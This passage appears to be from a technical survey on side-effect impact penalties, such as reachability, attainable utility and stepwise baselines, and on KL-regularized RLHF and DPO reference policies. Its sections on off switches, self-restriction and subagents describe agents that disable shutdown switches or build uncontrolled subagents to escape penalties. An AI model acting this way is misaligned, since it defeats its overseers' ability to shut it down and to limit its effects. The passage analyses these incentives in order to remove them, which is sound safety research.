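The off-switch results are less certain than the others. Turner and colleagues found that an agent using attainable utility with the starting-state baseline disabled the switch unless λ was greater than 1, while Krakovna and colleagues found that the agent did not disable it under any of their starting-state penalties. Krakovna and colleagues also note that the difference between counting losses and counting all changes did not appear in another gridworld, where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

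### Filtering future tasks

The 2020 paper derives an impact measure from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same surroundings. A broken vase rules out any future task that involves putting flowers in it. Each possible future task i is to reach a certain goal state. If F(i) is the probability of task i and N_i(s) is the number of steps needed to complete it from state s, the agent's bonus is proportional to

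Σ_i F(i) · γ^{N_i(s_t)}

This bonus by itself creates an interference incentive. Krakovna and colleagues give an example of a world that moves irreversibly from state x_0 to state x_1 unless the agent holds it at x_0. The agent can reach either state from x_0, but it can't reach x_0 from x_1. Keeping the world at x_0 therefore earns a larger bonus unless people are far more likely to want x_1 than x_0 (at least 100 times as likely when γ = 0.99).

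To remove this incentive, they use the baseline to filter the tasks. They simulate the default policy from the start to get the baseline state b_t, then imagine a second agent attempting the same future task from there. The real agent gets credit only when both have reached the goal, so the bonus becomes

Σ_i F(i) · γ^{max(N_i(s_t), N_i(b_t))}

In the sushi world, the diner has eaten the sushi in the baseline, so the second agent can never complete a task that requires it. Such tasks add nothing to the bonus, so the agent has no incentive to save the sushi.

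The proof that this works in deterministic worlds is short. The larger of the two step counts is at least N_i(b_t), so task i can never contribute more than F(i)·γ^{N_i(b_t)}. An agent that follows the default policy is always in state b_t and gets exactly this amount for every task at every step, so no other policy can earn a larger total bonus.

In deterministic worlds, the method also creates the same incentives as discounted relative reachability that counts only losses, so the agent still has a reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt unless the task reward prevents this.

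The proof fails when the environment includes chance events. Suppose a visitor has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase if the agent does nothing, and a future task requires the vase. If chance events in the agent's world and the baseline world are independent, the vase survives in both with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Guarding the vase from the visitor raises this probability to 0.9, so the agent has a reason to interfere. The incentive disappears if the same chance events occur in both worlds, because the probability is then 0.9 whether or not the agent guards the vase. Krakovna and colleagues propose this solution, but say it is unclear how to implement it outside a simulation.

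In the gridworld tests, an agent without the baseline took the sushi in every episode, and an agent with it never did. Both agents pushed the box to safety. An agent whose only bonus was for being able to return to the starting state still wedged the box in the corner.

These agents calculated the bonus from exact tables, which required too much memory for a larger puzzle with three boxes, so Krakovna and colleagues also tried a neural network that estimates the bonus. With the network, the baseline reduced the rate of interference in the sushi world from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode. In the large puzzle, the agent still caused an average of 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no bonus.

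Outside gridworlds, it can be hard to tell whether an action is reversible. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 errors that language models had made while using software tools, such as enabling roaming on the wrong phone line, and looked for permitted actions that would fix each one. They demonstrated fixes for 57 and proved that 15 were impossible to fix, but could not determine whether the other 57 were fixable.

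Reachability also assumes that the agent would follow the best possible route back. Of the 57 errors with a demonstrated fix, 12 were never corrected by any model in the study, even with repair guidance. An undiscounted reachability measure would treat these errors as reversible and might not penalize them.

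## Impact penalties measured one action at a time

The starting-state baseline made agents take the diner's sushi, and the initial inaction baseline made them put the rescued vase back on the belt. To avoid both failures, Turner and colleagues proposed the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state the world would now be in if the agent had skipped only its last action. This baseline changes with each action the agent takes, much like a reference policy that developers update during training.

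### Charging each action once

Turner and colleagues combined the new baseline with attainable utility. Let Q_j(s, a) be the most the agent could earn from auxiliary reward function j if it took action a in state s and pursued j from then on. If ∅ is the no-op, the penalty for an action is, up to a scaling factor,

dev(s, a) = (1/m) Σ_j |Q_j(s, a) − Q_j(s, ∅)|

Doing nothing is always free, because the two terms are then equal. The agent therefore gains nothing by interfering with the sushi.

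The formula also removes the reason to put the vase back. Suppose moving the vase on or off the belt changes the agent's prospects by c, and saving it earns a reward of 50. Taking the vase off incurs a penalty of c. From the next step on, the baseline also contains a safe vase, so leaving it off adds no further penalty, while putting it back would add another c. The agent's total is 50 − c if it leaves the vase off and 50 − 2c if it puts it back, so leaving it off is better for any positive c. With the initial inaction baseline, leaving it off incurred a penalty of 18c.

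Other people's reactions also become part of the baseline. If a robot moves a vase and a visitor later decides to break it, the robot's next no-op starts from a world where the visitor has already made that decision.

The penalty is also easier to calculate, because it depends only on the previous state. The initial inaction baseline requires knowing how long the agent has been running, as Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, points out. (Vika is Krakovna's name on the LessWrong forum.)

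### Looking ahead with inaction rollouts

Comparing only the next state misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on the last step, so the agent never receives a penalty for breaking it.

An inaction rollout fixes this by predicting what will happen after a state if the agent does nothing from then on. The penalty compares two rollouts, one that starts with the agent's action and one that starts with a no-op. The vase breaks in the first rollout and survives in the second, so the agent receives the penalty when it lets go of the vase.

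Turner and colleagues show how much this can matter for an off switch. Suppose the switch shuts the agent down unless the agent disables it within two steps, and the only auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on. Disabling the switch on the first step should carry a large penalty, because it prevents a permanent shutdown. But the one-step comparison gives a penalty of only 1, because after one no-op the agent could still disable the switch on the second step. Comparing with an actual shutdown gives a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at their discount factor of 0.996.

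They tested these choices in five gridworlds. The first agent in the table used attainable utility with the stepwise baseline, counted all changes and used rollouts of up to nine steps. Each of the next four agents differed from it in one feature.

| Agent | Box | Person in the way | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, all changes, rollouts | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
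| Without rollouts | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Counting losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Initial inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Relative reachability, initial inaction, losses only | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

Only the first agent passed every test. The agents with rollouts had perfect models of their small worlds, which a robot in a house would not have.

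### A larger test

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied the method to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns. The side-effect score measures how much the agent disturbs green cells, which do not affect its reward.

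The researchers used one auxiliary reward function, which a neural network generated from random exploration of the game. They compared each action with a single no-op and did not use rollouts. The table compares the results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
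| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | similar |

The penalty reduced side effects on all four tasks and lowered the reward on only one. The size of the reduction is less certain, because in a separate set of runs on the first task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects instead of 28%. The researchers also tested the agents on the same levels used for training. Using four or eight auxiliary functions worked worse than using one, and the agent stopped moving when λ was large enough.

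Agents with a simpler penalty on any change from the starting state caused fewer side effects on the second and fourth tasks, but earned less reward. They usually earned nothing when new cells appeared at random.

The researchers trained the agent with a stepwise baseline for the penalty but scored its side effects against initial inaction. The score compared the green cells at the end with where they would have been if the world had evolved without the agent.

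In 2025, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* still used the stepwise baseline, with a one-step comparison that counts only losses. In one of its gridworlds, a vat blocks the shortest route to the goal. Adding the penalty raised the share of vats left intact from 4% to 99.5%. But when a person was trapped in the vat, the penalty cut the rescue rate from 99% to 0.3%, because the unpenalized agent had been freeing people by accident when it smashed through the vat. Adding a reward for improving the person's prospects brought the rescue rate back to nearly 100%.

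The experiment does not test the cases where one-step comparisons and loss-only measures failed before, because smashing a vat causes damage immediately and these worlds have no off switch. In other recent work, Colaço Carr and colleagues compare against the starting state of each skill, and *Task Success Is Not Enough* compares against a list of permitted changes.

### The open door and the red light

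With rollouts, the penalty includes delayed effects, but it applies when the agent starts the process that causes them. After that, the agent has no reason to prevent the harm. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that must open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts that the vase will break, so the agent receives a penalty. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so walking away adds no further penalty. Closing the door would save the vase but would not remove the first penalty. If the measure counts all changes, closing the door adds a second penalty, because it changes what would have happened by default.

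Suppose the agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching the store, loses 1 for the time spent closing the door, and gets a penalty of 10 if the vase breaks. For the initial inaction baseline, we assume the penalty applies once, at the end of the trip.

| Behavior | Stepwise, losses only | Stepwise, all changes | Initial inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go and leave the door open | 40 | 40 | 40 |
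| Go and close the door | 39 | 29 | 49 |

No value of λ makes the stepwise agent go out and close the door. If the penalty for the vase is p, leaving the door open earns 50 − p, while closing it earns at most 49 − p. The agent leaves the door open when p is below 50 and stays at home when p is above 50.

In a more serious example from Vika, a car has to drive along a straight road to point B, and a pedestrian is crossing at a red light on the way. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps moving at a constant speed unless the agent acts. The rollout at the moment of acceleration therefore predicts that the car will hit the pedestrian, and the baseline penalizes the agent for the collision even if it plans to brake. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default, so running the light adds no penalty, while braking probably does. The initial inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to stop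 because it compares the outcome with a world where the car never set off and the pedestrian is unharmed.

### Which effects should an agent undo?

Closing the door and braking are both forms of offsetting, like putting the vase back on the belt. Vika distinguishes desirable from undesirable offsetting by whether the effect being undone is part of the task's purpose. The agent rescues the vase to keep it intact, so it should not undo that. It opens the door only to get to the store, and the draft is an unwanted side effect. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for both kinds of offsetting, while the initial inaction baseline allows both.

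Krakovna's answer is to return to initial inaction and pay the agent for every step on which the vase is safe.

If the designer can't write such a reward, Krakovna suggests restarting the baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. After the agent is rewarded for saving the vase, the new baseline is what would happen if it did nothing from that point. The vase is safe in that baseline, so putting it back would count as a departure. The agent going to the store gets no reward until it arrives, so its baseline still starts at home with the door closed, which gives it a reason to close the door behind it. Rollouts are still necessary at each restart, because otherwise the agent could escape the penalty for damage that has not happened yet.

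This method works only when rewards are rare and mark real progress. If the agent received a reward at every step, the baseline would restart each time and become stepwise again.

Lindner and colleagues make three objections to paying for every state in which the task stays done:

- A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing the task may also be large enough to make it ignore side effects of those states.
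- Some tasks have no distinct point of completion and earn rewards throughout.
- An agent that keeps earning after it has finished has a new reason to avoid shutdown.

The vase example illustrates the last objection. If the agent earns 5 points for each step on which the vase is safe, it loses 50 points when it is shut down ten steps early, although it has nothing left to do. Restarting the baseline avoids this problem because it doesn't require rewards after the task is complete. The second objection still applies, since a task with frequent rewards would keep restarting the baseline.

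Lindner and colleagues propose separating the two kinds of offsetting with a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The designer marks the goal state, and the baseline keeps the agent from interfering with that state's direct effects. The agent may offset anything else. The vase stays intact because it is off the belt, so the agent must leave the vase alone. The draft comes from the open door, not from being at the store, so the agent may close the door.

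The designer would need a causal graph of the agent's surroundings. Lindner and colleagues also leave open how to handle tasks without a distinct goal state. The rule could protect harmful results of the task, too. If the goal is to fill a tank and the full tank leaks into the room below, the agent would have to leave the leak alone because it is an effect of the goal.

### Agents that restrict themselves

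Armstrong, commenting on Vika's post, argued that the stepwise penalty makes an agent dynamically inconsistent, meaning that it would give up some reward now to restrict its own later choices. It would do this because attainable utility depends on what the agent *could* do, so the agent can lower its penalties by making itself unable to do things.

Suppose an agent must walk eight squares along a corridor to press a blue button. A red button lies just south of the middle square, so the agent starts five moves from it, passes within one move of it, and finishes five moves away. The only auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for reaching the red button, so its value from d moves away is γ^d. If γ is 0.9, this value rises from 0.59 to 0.90 at the middle square, then falls back to 0.59. The stepwise penalties add up to 0.62, although the agent never touches the red button.

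Now suppose the agent can first disable its ability to move south for 12 turns, without using up a turn. The fastest way to the red button is then to walk to the middle square, wait there and move south on turn 13. The value of the auxiliary function drops from 0.59 to 0.25, so the penalty is 0.34. During the walk, moving and standing still leave the agent with the same wait, so there are no more penalties. The total penalty is 0.28 lower than if the agent had not disabled the move, which it never intended to make.

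Armstrong found the same problem with the starting-state and initial inaction baselines. It arises because the deviation measure is calculated as if the agent will use its best available policy. If the measure depended only on the state of the world, such as the level of a water tank, the agent would not have this reason to restrict itself.

An agent could also build a second agent to act for it. Under a stepwise baseline without rollouts, the first agent could then do nothing forever and incur no further penalty, whatever the second agent did. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* concludes that an agent in a deterministic world can get around every deviation measure this way.

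An agent could also build the subagent without a penalty. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong imagines a robot that builds a subagent and programs it to wait for two turns. During those turns, the robot could still walk to the red button as quickly as before, so its attainable utility doesn't change and it incurs no penalty. By the time the subagent starts moving, the robot is doing only no-ops.

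In the discussion of *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Krakovna replied that a subagent's actions are delayed effects of building it, so rollouts should catch them if the auxiliary functions cover something the subagent will do. A designer could include a function that rewards reaching any state other than the one before the subagent existed. Armstrong answered that the penalty for building the subagent must be larger than the penalty for doing the task in other ways, and that a subagent could control the auxiliary rewards precisely enough to keep its own penalty low.

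Both agreed that rollouts in effect turn the stepwise baseline into an initial inaction baseline that starts when the agent builds the subagent. But that baseline has loopholes too. In another of Armstrong's examples, the penalty applies only if the robot gets closer to the red button than it was at the start. The robot can avoid the penalty by taking a winding 28-step route to the blue button. A subagent can take the direct 9-step route without penalty, because having the subagent near the red button does not make it easier for the robot to press it. The robot therefore gains by building a subagent if building it takes fewer than 19 steps.

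This works only if the subagent doesn't take orders from the robot. If the robot could tell the subagent to press the red button, the subagent's position would count towards the robot's own abilities. So the penalty rewards the robot for creating a machine it cannot control, which is worrying in a method meant to keep AI systems cautious.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

A car at highway speed will probably crash if its driver does nothing. Lindner and colleagues say this problem is worst for the stepwise baseline, because it compares each action with letting go of the wheel at that step. If the measure counts all changes, the agent is penalized each time it steers around a bend, since steering prevents the crash that doing nothing would have caused.

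Initial inaction avoids this if the car starts parked, but not if the agent takes over from a human driver on the highway, because the car is already moving in the baseline.

Rollouts cause a related problem because they simulate the agent doing nothing after its next action. An agent that jumps is therefore penalized for a fall, even if it knows how to land. Lindner and colleagues suggest predicting what the agent would actually do afterwards, for example by using its current policy.

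Researchers also disagree about what the baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues think it should be a safe policy, and suggest that experts could design one for each task, although this takes time and isn't always possible. Krakovna and colleagues want it to describe what happens by default, even if that is bad, so that the agent isn't penalized for outcomes it didn't cause. A safe driving policy would be a better fallback for the car, but it wouldn't show what would have happened without the agent.

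As a compromise, Turner suggested in the discussion of Vika's post training a simple policy that behaves normally and using it in place of the no-op. The penalty would then measure how far each action departs from ordinary behavior. Another commenter suggested comparing both braking and not braking with the current state, in which the pedestrian is still alive. Turner liked this idea but thought it would give the agent a strong reason to avoid shutdown. The agent is on in the current state, so letting someone turn it off would count as a large change.

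### When every action has large effects

In a chaotic world, tiny disturbances grow until they change almost everything. If an agent's footsteps can alter next month's weather, the world after any action will look very different from the world after a no-op. Lindner and colleagues point out that the penalty is then about the same for a hurricane as for an ordinary change in the wind, so a large λ stops the agent from acting at all, while a small one lets it cause serious harm.

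A coarser description of the world helps only partly, since even a coarse description includes the weather. Better predictions make the problem worse, because a more capable agent can foresee more of each step's consequences.

Lindner and colleagues propose comparing probability distributions instead of single trajectories, following Armstrong and Levinstein's earlier argument. Suppose the chance of rain on a given day is 30% whatever the agent does, but each step it takes re-randomizes the weather. A trajectory with the step and one without it will differ in whether it rains 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). The two distributions are identical, so a penalty that compares them is zero. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact penalty that worked this way.

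The example of the visitor with a 10% chance of knocking over a vase is a reason to compare single trajectories rather than distributions. Krakovna and colleagues want the agent to leave the visitor alone when the visitor would break the vase, and to keep the vase intact otherwise. Comparing distributions can't enforce this, because an agent could keep the visitor out of the room and then break the vase itself 10% of the time. The vase would be as likely to break as in the baseline, so a penalty based only on its final condition would be zero. Holding chance events fixed in both worlds would expose the agent's interference, but in a chaotic world it would also make every footstep look like a major change.

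## How the reference policy shapes the trained model

Lindner and colleagues wanted impact penalties that compare probability distributions, and the KL penalty in language-model training already does this. However, it depends only on how probable each response is, not on the response's effects on the world.

### Training from feedback

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual three stages of training a language model. Pretraining teaches the model to predict text, and supervised fine-tuning teaches it to imitate good responses. The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to earn more of a reward based on those predictions. The KL penalty keeps its responses plausible under the fine-tuned model.

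Without a penalty, the best policy gives the highest-scoring response every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that even a perfect reward would not prevent this. A model that has found the best possible short story would tell it to everyone who asked for one.

### The best policy for a given reference

With the divergence written out, the objective for a single prompt is

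J(π) = Σ_y π(y)·r(y) − β·Σ_y π(y)·log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

*Learning When to Think* (2026) finds its maximum by setting derivatives to zero. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, uses an identity that gives a shorter proof. We start by defining a candidate:

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β·log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β·log Z. If we substitute this into the objective, the reference terms cancel and leave

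J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the only optimal policy.

To calculate the trained model's probabilities, we multiply each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward, then rescale the results to sum to 1. Suppose there are three possible responses, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The table gives their probabilities, in that order, for three references and three values of β.

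| Reference | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.74, 0.20, 0.06 | 0.43, 0.32, 0.26 | 0.03, 0.14, 0.84 |
| Uniform | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 0.02, 0.12, 0.87 | 0.00, 0.02, 0.98 |
| 0.90, 0.10, 0 | 0.77, 0.23, 0 | 0.55, 0.45, 0 | 0.14, 0.86, 0 |

With the same rewards and β = 1, the worst response remains the most likely under the first reference, while the best response becomes the most likely under the uniform reference. Under the first reference, the best response becomes the most likely only when β falls below about 0.44.

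In the last row, the best response never appears under the reference policy. Multiplying zero by any number gives zero, so the model cannot learn a response to which the reference gives zero probability. Real models give almost every response some probability, but it can be tiny. If a response is 10^20 times less likely than another, it needs a reward advantage of 46β to become equally likely. *SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) explains that training also learns only from the responses it samples, so the model effectively cannot learn rare ones.

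### A new reference is a new reward

Suppose we replace the reference π_old with π_new. Since log(π/π_new) equals log(π/π_old) − log(π_new/π_old), we can write the new objective as

E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_new) = E[r + β·log(π_new/π_old)] − β·KL(π‖π_old)

Switching references therefore has exactly the same effect as keeping the old one and adding β·log(π_new/π_old) to the reward. In the example, moving from the first reference to the uniform one with β = 1 adds −0.99, 1.31 and 3.51 to the three rewards. This widens the gap between the best and worst responses from 2 points to 6.5.

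The penalty limits how far the model moves from the reference policy, and the reference policy also influences where the model ends up. Every tendency of the reference policy that makes one response more likely than another, such as writing long answers or avoiding disagreement, counts as part of the reward. A larger β gives these tendencies more weight.

Lee and colleagues deliberately shape the trained model by multiplying the reference policy by a "guide" q, which they choose to favor unusual lines of reasoning. This adds β·log q to the reward. On three sets of mathematics problems, the guide raised both the share of problems a 7-billion-parameter model solved in one attempt and the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts.

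### The reference as a prior

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' theorem, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and then rescales. Korbak and colleagues therefore read π_ref as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof for an agent's whole sequence of steps.

On this reading, we could also reach the target without training, by drawing responses from the reference and discarding some of them. In the example with β = 1, we keep every response with a reward of 2, 37% of those with a reward of 1 and 14% of those with a reward of 0. The first reference then yields the same 0.74, 0.20 and 0.06, though we discard five of every six draws. Korbak and colleagues value this separation between choosing a target and approximating it, because a developer can then tell a badly chosen target from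 a failure to reach it.

The reference policy is only partly like a Bayesian prior. A prior usually expresses a belief about what is true, but a reference probability of 90% means only that the earlier model writes that response 90% of the time, not that the response is probably good. The developer also chooses how strong the evidence is, since halving β squares the factor exp(r/β). Korbak and colleagues admit that their account offers little help in choosing such settings. It also doesn't explain why the average reward during training rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

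Training may also stop well before the model reaches the posterior given by the formula for π*. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping early. When training stops early, the starting model shapes the result because training has not moved far from it.

### Two directions of KL

KL divergence is not symmetric. The usual penalty is the reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), which is large when the model gives responses that the reference would almost never give. The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), is large when the model stops giving responses that the reference does give. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves that supervised fine-tuning minimizes a forward KL from the demonstrations to the model. Supervised fine-tuning therefore strongly penalizes the model for dropping anything demonstrated.

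If we use the forward KL as the penalty, the best policy changes. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive it as

π(y) = β·π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The table compares the two penalties in our example, with β = 1.

| Reference | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
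|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.74, 0.20, 0.06 | 0.45, 0.09, 0.47 |
| Uniform | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 0.13, 0.22, 0.65 |
| 0.90, 0.10, 0 | 0.77, 0.23, 0 | 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 |

Training with a forward KL penalty raises the probability of the rare, best response from 1% to 47%. In the last row, the trained model gives 45% probability to a response that the reference never gives (Λ is then exactly 2). The penalty increases when the model neglects the reference's common responses, but adding new responses barely increases it. It therefore does little to prevent strange outputs that happen to get a high reward.

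Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, say that developers rarely use the forward KL at scale because it makes training unstable. But according to GX-Chen and colleagues, GRPO, a popular training algorithm, may have estimated the forward KL when its designers meant to use the reverse. In a mathematics test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) got better results from the reverse KL, probably because the forward KL kept the model's choices more random than the task required.

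### Why answers become less varied

Reinforcement learning often makes a model's answers better but more alike. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern in tasks with checkable answers, where models solve more problems than before training when given one attempt, but often fewer when given many.

GX-Chen and colleagues trace the loss of variety to the objective. Answers with equal rewards keep the proportions they had under the reference policy, as in the earlier example of a 90–10 split, and neither a different β nor the forward KL changes that. If the rewards differ, a small β exaggerates the difference. With β = 0.001, which they call a common setting, if two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and one earns 0.1 more reward, it becomes about 10^43 times as likely as the other. The forward KL does not prevent such collapse. *All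 Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that under the forward KL, if the best strategy earns at least Δ more reward than any other, the others together get a probability of at most β/Δ.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, instead blame the way training approaches its target. J(π) contains a reverse KL from the model to π*, and a model that minimizes it may concentrate on only some of π*'s likely answers. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this happens only if the model is not flexible enough to match π*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines that case and finds that a small β makes the problem worse, because any gain in the share of valid answers then matters more than staying close to the base model.

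We can test these explanations against each other. For the 90–10 split, the formula predicts a ratio of 9 to 1 after training. If the ratio is 1,000 to 1, the reference explains only a factor of 9, and the rest must come from imperfect training or from the model's limits. *ARMOR* (2026) offers some evidence that this happens in practice. Raising β sharply reduced the reverse KL but lowered the forward KL much more slowly, which suggests the model was still losing some of the reference's ways of reasoning.

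GX-Chen and colleagues propose cancelling the reference's preferences among good answers only. Their method picks a good answer z that the reference finds likely, and gives every other good answer y a reward of r(z) + β·log[π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)]. Suppose a response in our example counts as good if its reward is at least 1. With the first reference, the second response is then z, and the third gets a reward of 3.2. The best policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.65, 0.18 and 0.18, so the two good responses are equally likely. The method improved quality and diversity in language models and in models that design molecules.

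Other remedies change different parts of the objective. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that the KL penalty no longer has to counteract the collapse. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared its CoKL penalty with an entropy bonus, both directions of KL and another divergence in a simulation with several correct answers. CoKL preserved more of the correct answers at high accuracy, while the alternatives either lost accuracy or moved further from the reference policy's mix of correct answers.

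### Candidates for the reference

The supervised fine-tuned model is the standard reference, and Cha and Cho name InstructGPT and Claude as examples of systems trained this way. It already follows instructions, so keeping the trained model close to it preserves useful behavior. But a reference trained on narrow demonstrations can be overconfident. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) studied agents with continuous actions and found that the penalty explodes where the reference's variance is near zero.

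The pretrained model assigns probability to a wider range of text, including the offensive and dishonest kinds in its training data. Using it as the reference makes more behaviors reachable, so the reward has to remove more of them.

A uniform reference treats all n possible responses alike. The penalty becomes

−KL(π‖uniform) = H(π) − log n

where H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how spread out its choices are. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves the general version. The developer is then paying the model an entropy bonus for variety. This works for a game with a few sensible moves, but most strings of words are nonsense. Suppose one good response has a reward of 2 and a million nonsense responses have a reward of 0. With β = 1, the best policy gives the good response less than one chance in 100,000. The bonus has to be much weaker, with β below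 about 0.14, before the good response outweighs the nonsense.

Whether the penalty helps also depends on the quality of the reference policy. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a theoretical study, concludes that staying close to a capable base model preserves diversity but somewhat reduces training accuracy, while staying close to a weak one can hinder learning.

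### The zero of an implicit reward

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It relies on the formula we used to derive π*, r(y) = β·log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β·log Z. When we compare two responses to the same prompt, β·log Z is the same for both and cancels. DPO therefore assigns each response an implicit reward,

r̂(y) = β·log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

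and trains the model to give the preferred response y_w a higher implicit reward than the rejected response y_l, by minimizing

−log σ(r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

This reward is zero when the trained model and the reference policy are equally likely to give a response, positive when the trained model is more likely to give it, and negative when the trained model is less likely to. Raheja and Pochhi note that the reward is undefined when the reference policy gives a response zero probability, and unreliable when that probability is very small.

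A model can therefore rank two responses correctly by implicit reward and still be more likely to give the worse one. Suppose the reference gives the preferred response a probability of 1% and the rejected one 10%, and training changes these to 3% and 6%. The implicit rewards are then 1.10β and −0.51β, so the preferred response ranks higher, but the model is still twice as likely to give the rejected one.

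Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) measured this gap in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained two models with about 7 billion parameters on 64,000 comparisons. The table shows how often the one based on Mistral 7B ranked new pairs correctly.

| β | By implicit reward | By the model's own probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% |
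| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% |

With β = 0.1, a setting that earlier projects had used, the model's own probabilities ranked pairs no better than a coin toss.

β matters so much because the loss weights each pair's effect on the update by σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)), which is 0.5 at the start. If the reference makes the rejected response 90 times as likely as the preferred one, as with the worst and best responses in our example, then by the time the model makes them equally likely, the weight has fallen to 0.01 with β = 1, but only to 0.39 with β = 0.1. With a large β, the pair therefore loses most of its effect on training before the ranking can reverse.

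Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, derive a condition on the reference:

log[π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)] > −[r(y_w) − r(y_l)]/β

If the reference fails the test, they argue, the two methods optimize different objectives, because DPO rewards improvement over the reference even when the model still gives the wrong response a higher probability. The first reference in our example fails the test for the best and worst responses, since −4.5 is less than −2.

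However, RLHF's best policy has the same fault, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. It gives the worst response a probability of 0.74 and the best 0.06. The derivation of DPO doesn't require π* to rank responses correctly either. With unlimited data that fits the assumed model of human choices, and a flexible enough policy, π* minimizes the DPO loss whether or not the condition holds. The condition is more useful as a test of whether the reference is good enough for either method to rank responses as people do. Yang and colleagues propose adding a constraint that the model must prefer y_w outright, which overrides the reference where it disagrees with people.

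### Experiments with other references

Liu and colleagues also trained the same model with different references. The scores in the table come from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares each response with one of its own. Each score is the best result across several values of β.

| Reference | Mistral-based model | Tulu 2 model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| The model's own starting point | 16.25 | 10.46 |
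| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 15.37 | 11.17 |
| A model that doesn't see the prompt | 13.63 | not tested |
| None (entropy bonus) | 12.84 | not tested |

Dropping the reference lowered the Mistral-based model's score and roughly doubled the length of its answers, from 359 to 745. Stronger references helped only in some pairings. The Llama model scores 34.40 by itself, compared with 20.55 for the other reference, but it was the worse choice for the Mistral-based model. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference has to resemble the model in training. The best pairings fit this, since the two Mistral models share a base and Tulu 2 descends from Llama 2, but the evidence is limited to two models and two references.

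Much of the gain in the best result may have come from imitating the stronger reference rather than from the human-style comparisons. By the added-reward identity, using a stronger reference in place of the model's own starting point adds β·log(π_strong/π_self) to the reward, which rewards the model for imitating the stronger one. The best β was 1 with the stronger reference, compared with 0.01 with the model's own starting point, so this extra term was weighted heavily. The trained model also scored 20.25, close to the reference's 20.55.

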